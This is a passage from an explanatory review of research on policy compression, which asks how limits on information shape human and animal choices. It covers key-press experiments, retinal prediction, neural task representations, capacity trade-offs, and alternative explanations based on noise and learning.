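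| Information used (bits) | $b$ | Takes the bridge when it is right | Takes the bridge when the tunnel is right | Right route overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.44 | 2.9 | 99% | 21% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 2.2 | 98% | 44% | 90% |
| 0.11 | 1.7 | 99% | 70% | 85% |
| 0 | 1.4 or less | 100% | 100% | 80% |

As the limit tightens, the driver develops a habit of taking the bridge, so nearly all the errors happen on tunnel mornings. With this habit, the driver can be right 90% of the time using 0.25 bits. A driver who made errors on 10% of both kinds of morning would be just as accurate but would use 0.36 bits.

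### Three experiments with images and keys

Lai and Gershman recruited 200 people online for three tasks. In each task, people saw one of three images, pressed one of three keys and either earned a point or didn't. They had to learn which keys earned points for which images.

One task varied how often the images appeared. When one image appeared on 60% of trials, people who chose wrongly for a rarer image tended to press the common image's key, although the other wrong key was equally likely to be rewarded. The bias was small, at 0.25 standard deviations for one of the rarer images and 0.15 for the other. It did not appear when all three images were equally common.

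In one version of another task, one key always gave a reward for every image, and two of the images also had a second key that always gave one. People preferred the shared key by about 0.3 standard deviations. They also used less information and earned more reward than when each image had its own key. But a limit on information isn't needed to explain this preference. Lai and Gershman had told people that several images might share a best key, so it was reasonable to try a successful key on the next image, and people who did so had no reason to look for another.

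The last task cut the time for each response from two seconds to one. Two of the three images shared a best key, and the third had its own. Under time pressure, policy complexity and reward both fell by about half a standard deviation. People pressed the shared key more often for the third image, but they did not press the third image's key detectably more often for the other two. If time pressure had only made people press keys at random, both errors should have increased.

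The theory also predicts that people who use more information respond more slowly. If the brain reads out a stored code at a constant rate, a longer code takes longer to read. Policy complexity and response time were correlated in all three tasks, with coefficients between 0.51 and 0.67.

Most people earned less reward than they could have with the information they used. Lai and Gershman say other errors must contribute, possibly including habits of movement and a tendency to repeat the last action. When they reanalysed earlier data from 40 people, the bias towards common actions grew slightly as the number of images increased, but not steadily.

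### Choosing among more actions

In *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, Liu and Gershman (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with six images and seven keys. For each image, one numbered key earned 1 point and the others lost 0.18. A safe key always earned 0.2. People had 2, 1 or 0.5 seconds to respond, and lost a point if they were late.

With shorter deadlines, people used less information, earned less, tried fewer keys and pressed the safe key more often, as the theory predicts. Most earned fairly close to the most they could with the information they used. People who used only some of the keys could not reach the best reward for the full set, which explained part of their shortfall. But 13 of the 75 people in the analysis earned less than they would have by always pressing the safe key. Liu and Gershman suggest that these people may have learned the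 values of the keys inaccurately, which the theory doesn't cover. The analysis leaves out 26 people who missed at least 20 deadlines, so it may understate how badly people cope with time pressure.

People may have reasons to press the safe key other than a limit on information. Guessing among the six numbered keys earns about 0.02 points on average, and a numbered key is better than the safe one only if its chance of being right exceeds about 32%. Anyone who hasn't had time to recognise the image, for whatever reason, therefore scores better on average by pressing the safe key.

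### Is it a limit or a price?

People may use little information because they can't use more or because more isn't worth the effort. Lai and Gershman's experiments could not distinguish between these explanations. Average policy complexity was about the same across the standard versions of their three tasks, as we would expect if capacity were fixed, but the rewards and time limits were also similar.

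*Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making* (Liu, Gershman and Bari, 2025) reports four experiments that varied the pause between trials, the number of images and the size of the reward. In one, 97 people had three minutes to earn as much as they could. For each of four images, one key paid 75% of the time and each of the other three paid 25% of the time.

Suppose a person can either press any key without looking at the image, which takes 0.3 seconds and earns an average reward of 0.375, or identify the image and press its best key, which takes 0.9 seconds and earns 0.75. If the next trial starts immediately, pressing without looking earns 1.25 per second and identifying the image earns only 0.83. With a two-second pause after each trial, pressing without looking earns 0.16 per second and identifying the image earns 0.26. A person trying to earn as much as possible should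 therefore use more information when the pauses are longer.

Liu and colleagues say that people's policy complexity is neither the same in every task, as a fixed budget of bits would imply, nor always at its maximum, as it would be for someone with unlimited capacity who ignored time. *An information-theoretic perspective on speed-accuracy trade-offs and set-size effects* (2024) likewise reports from two experiments that people adjust their policy complexity to how valuable time is.

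The models that fitted best in Liu and colleagues' experiments included a mental penalty proportional to the square of policy complexity, as well as a penalty for time. Under the squared penalty, the second bit of complexity adds three times as much as the first. This looks more like a rising penalty than a fixed limit on complexity, although a steep enough penalty would be hard to distinguish from a limit. Liu and colleagues preregistered their tests of behaviour but not their comparison of penalty formulas.

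### What retinal cells keep

Ganglion cells in the retina send the eye's signals to the brain. For *Predictive information in a sensory population* (2013), Palmer, Marre and colleagues recorded 53 of these cells from a salamander while a dark bar moved on a light background. The bar had inertia but received random pushes, so its path was only partly predictable.

The best prediction of the bar's path requires only its current position and velocity, but knowing both exactly would take infinitely many bits. With a limited number of bits, the quality of the prediction depends on how they are divided between the two. In an example from Palmer and colleagues, 0.42 bits about the past provide 0.40 bits about the future if they mostly describe position, but only 0.18 if they mostly describe velocity. One can calculate the most that any given amount of information about the past could reveal about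 the future.

Palmer and colleagues measured what the cells conveyed about the future by showing 30 continuations of the bar's path, each after 100 different beginnings. If the cells' activity just before a continuation began differed between continuations, it contained information about what was coming. One group of five cells carried 0.11 bits about the past, which could provide at most 0.097 bits about the future. The group achieved 98% of that maximum, give or take 39 percentage points. Cells this close to the maximum carry little of the useless memory that wastes energy in Still and colleagues' theory.

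Each of the 53 cells belonged to at least one group near the maximum, but many groups were not near it. The first result is less striking given that each cell belongs to more than 270,000 possible groups of five. With measurements this uncertain, some groups could appear close to the maximum by luck. *Learning to make external sensory stimulus predictions using internal correlations in populations* (2017), which also analysed 53 salamander cells, found that all of its example cells carried a lot of information about the past, but only two carried much about the future.

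The bar's smooth movement also makes prediction fairly easy, since its position changes little from one moment to the next. The retina still has to compensate for a delay, because its activity is most informative about where the bar was roughly 80 milliseconds earlier. The experiment is evidence that some groups of cells use their few bits efficiently, but it doesn't show why they carry so few.

### Remembering for prediction or for action

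*Compact task representations as a normative model for higher-order brain activity* (Berger and Machens, 2020) describes two ways to compress an animal's history. One preserves the animal's predictions of future observations, and the other preserves only a policy it has already learned. Berger and Machens call the second method policy compression, the same name Lai and Gershman use, but it preserves the best policy exactly, whereas Lai and Gershman's version accepts less reward in order to use less information.

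In one example, a monkey feels two vibrations three seconds apart and must report which had the higher frequency. The monkey only has to remember the first frequency to choose correctly, but it must also keep track of time during the delay to predict when the second vibration will come. With three possible frequencies and a delay of 30 time steps, it would need 90 states to predict the vibration and only three to choose correctly. Recorded activity in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex did not contain the precise timing that prediction would require. A version of the action-based model with noise and limited capacity reproduced the main patterns in the recordings.

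In the other example, mice hear a tone and must wait for a signal before licking left or right. If the delay is always the same, a mouse can prepare its lick before the signal, so the compressed state has to track time. If the delay is random, tracking time doesn't help, and one state for each direction is enough. In recordings, neural activity changed during fixed delays and stayed steady during random ones, which fits the theory.

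These matches depend on Berger and Machens's assumption that the mice prepare their movements during a fixed delay and the monkeys don't. If the monkeys also prepared, the action-based state would have to track time in their task too. The activity in the mice also changed more gradually than the model predicts. Berger and Machens suggest this may be a less precise way of keeping time that uses fewer resources.

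### How many tasks a mind can combine

Chimpanzees use at least 20 foraging techniques, while koalas eat only gum leaves. *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence* (Turner, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) models when limited capacity should lead to specialisation like the koala's. In the model, an agent starts in the centre of a three-by-three grid and must reach a goal that appears in one of two places. It knows which place, but can use only a limited number of bits of information about its situation.

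If the goals are on opposite edges, the agent needs one bit to choose a direction, and its performance drops sharply with less. Goals in neighbouring corners take more information to reach perfectly, but an agent with very little capacity does better with them because some of the same moves lead towards both. The number of tasks an agent can combine therefore depends on both its capacity and how much the tasks' solutions have in common.

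When one goal is closer or appears more often, the limited agent tends to specialise in it. When the goals are equally attractive, it moves towards each of them half the time, which Turner and colleagues call a coverall strategy. They predict that animals with small brains will show one of these two patterns, depending on their environment, but they don't test this on animals.

The prediction also depends on what the agent is trying to do. Turner and colleagues' agent imitates the best unlimited policy as closely as it can, rather than maximising reward. Suppose there are two possible goals, one of which is present 70% of the time, and the agent must choose between them in a single move with no information about which is present. By their measure, the closest imitation heads for the common goal 70% of the time and succeeds in 58% of cases. An agent that maximises reward always heads for the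 common goal, like the driver who always takes the bridge, and succeeds in 70% of cases.

### Other explanations for the same choices

If someone gets close to the best reward achievable with the information they use, that is weak evidence that a limit shaped their behaviour. For example, a driver with no limit on information might get distracted and take the wrong route on a random 10% of mornings. This driver uses 0.36 bits and is right 90% of the time, when the best possible result with that much information is about 93%. A researcher could easily mistake the driver for someone making nearly optimal use of a limited capacity.

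Errors that favour the common action are better evidence, but noise can also produce them. Suppose the driver relies on a road sign that is wrong a quarter of the time. When the sign recommends the tunnel, the bridge is still the right route on 57% of mornings, so even a driver with unlimited memory should ignore the sign and take the bridge every day. A person who sometimes confuses the images in an experiment has the same reason to favour the key for the common image.

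Learning and forgetting can also account for some of the findings. Collins and Frank (2012) found that people learned less efficiently when they had more images to learn, and attributed this to decay in working memory. *A rate-distortion theory analysis of human bounded rational learning* proposes instead that people give up some reward for a simpler policy. Lai and Gershman compared their theory of policy compression with a model that combines working memory and reinforcement learning, which did not reproduce the bias towards common actions. However, they could not determine which version of their theory was right, because several fitted about equally well.

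Lai and Gershman cite evidence that in games with no explicit reward, people sometimes seek out more complex policies rather than simpler ones, perhaps because complex policies give them more control over what happens.
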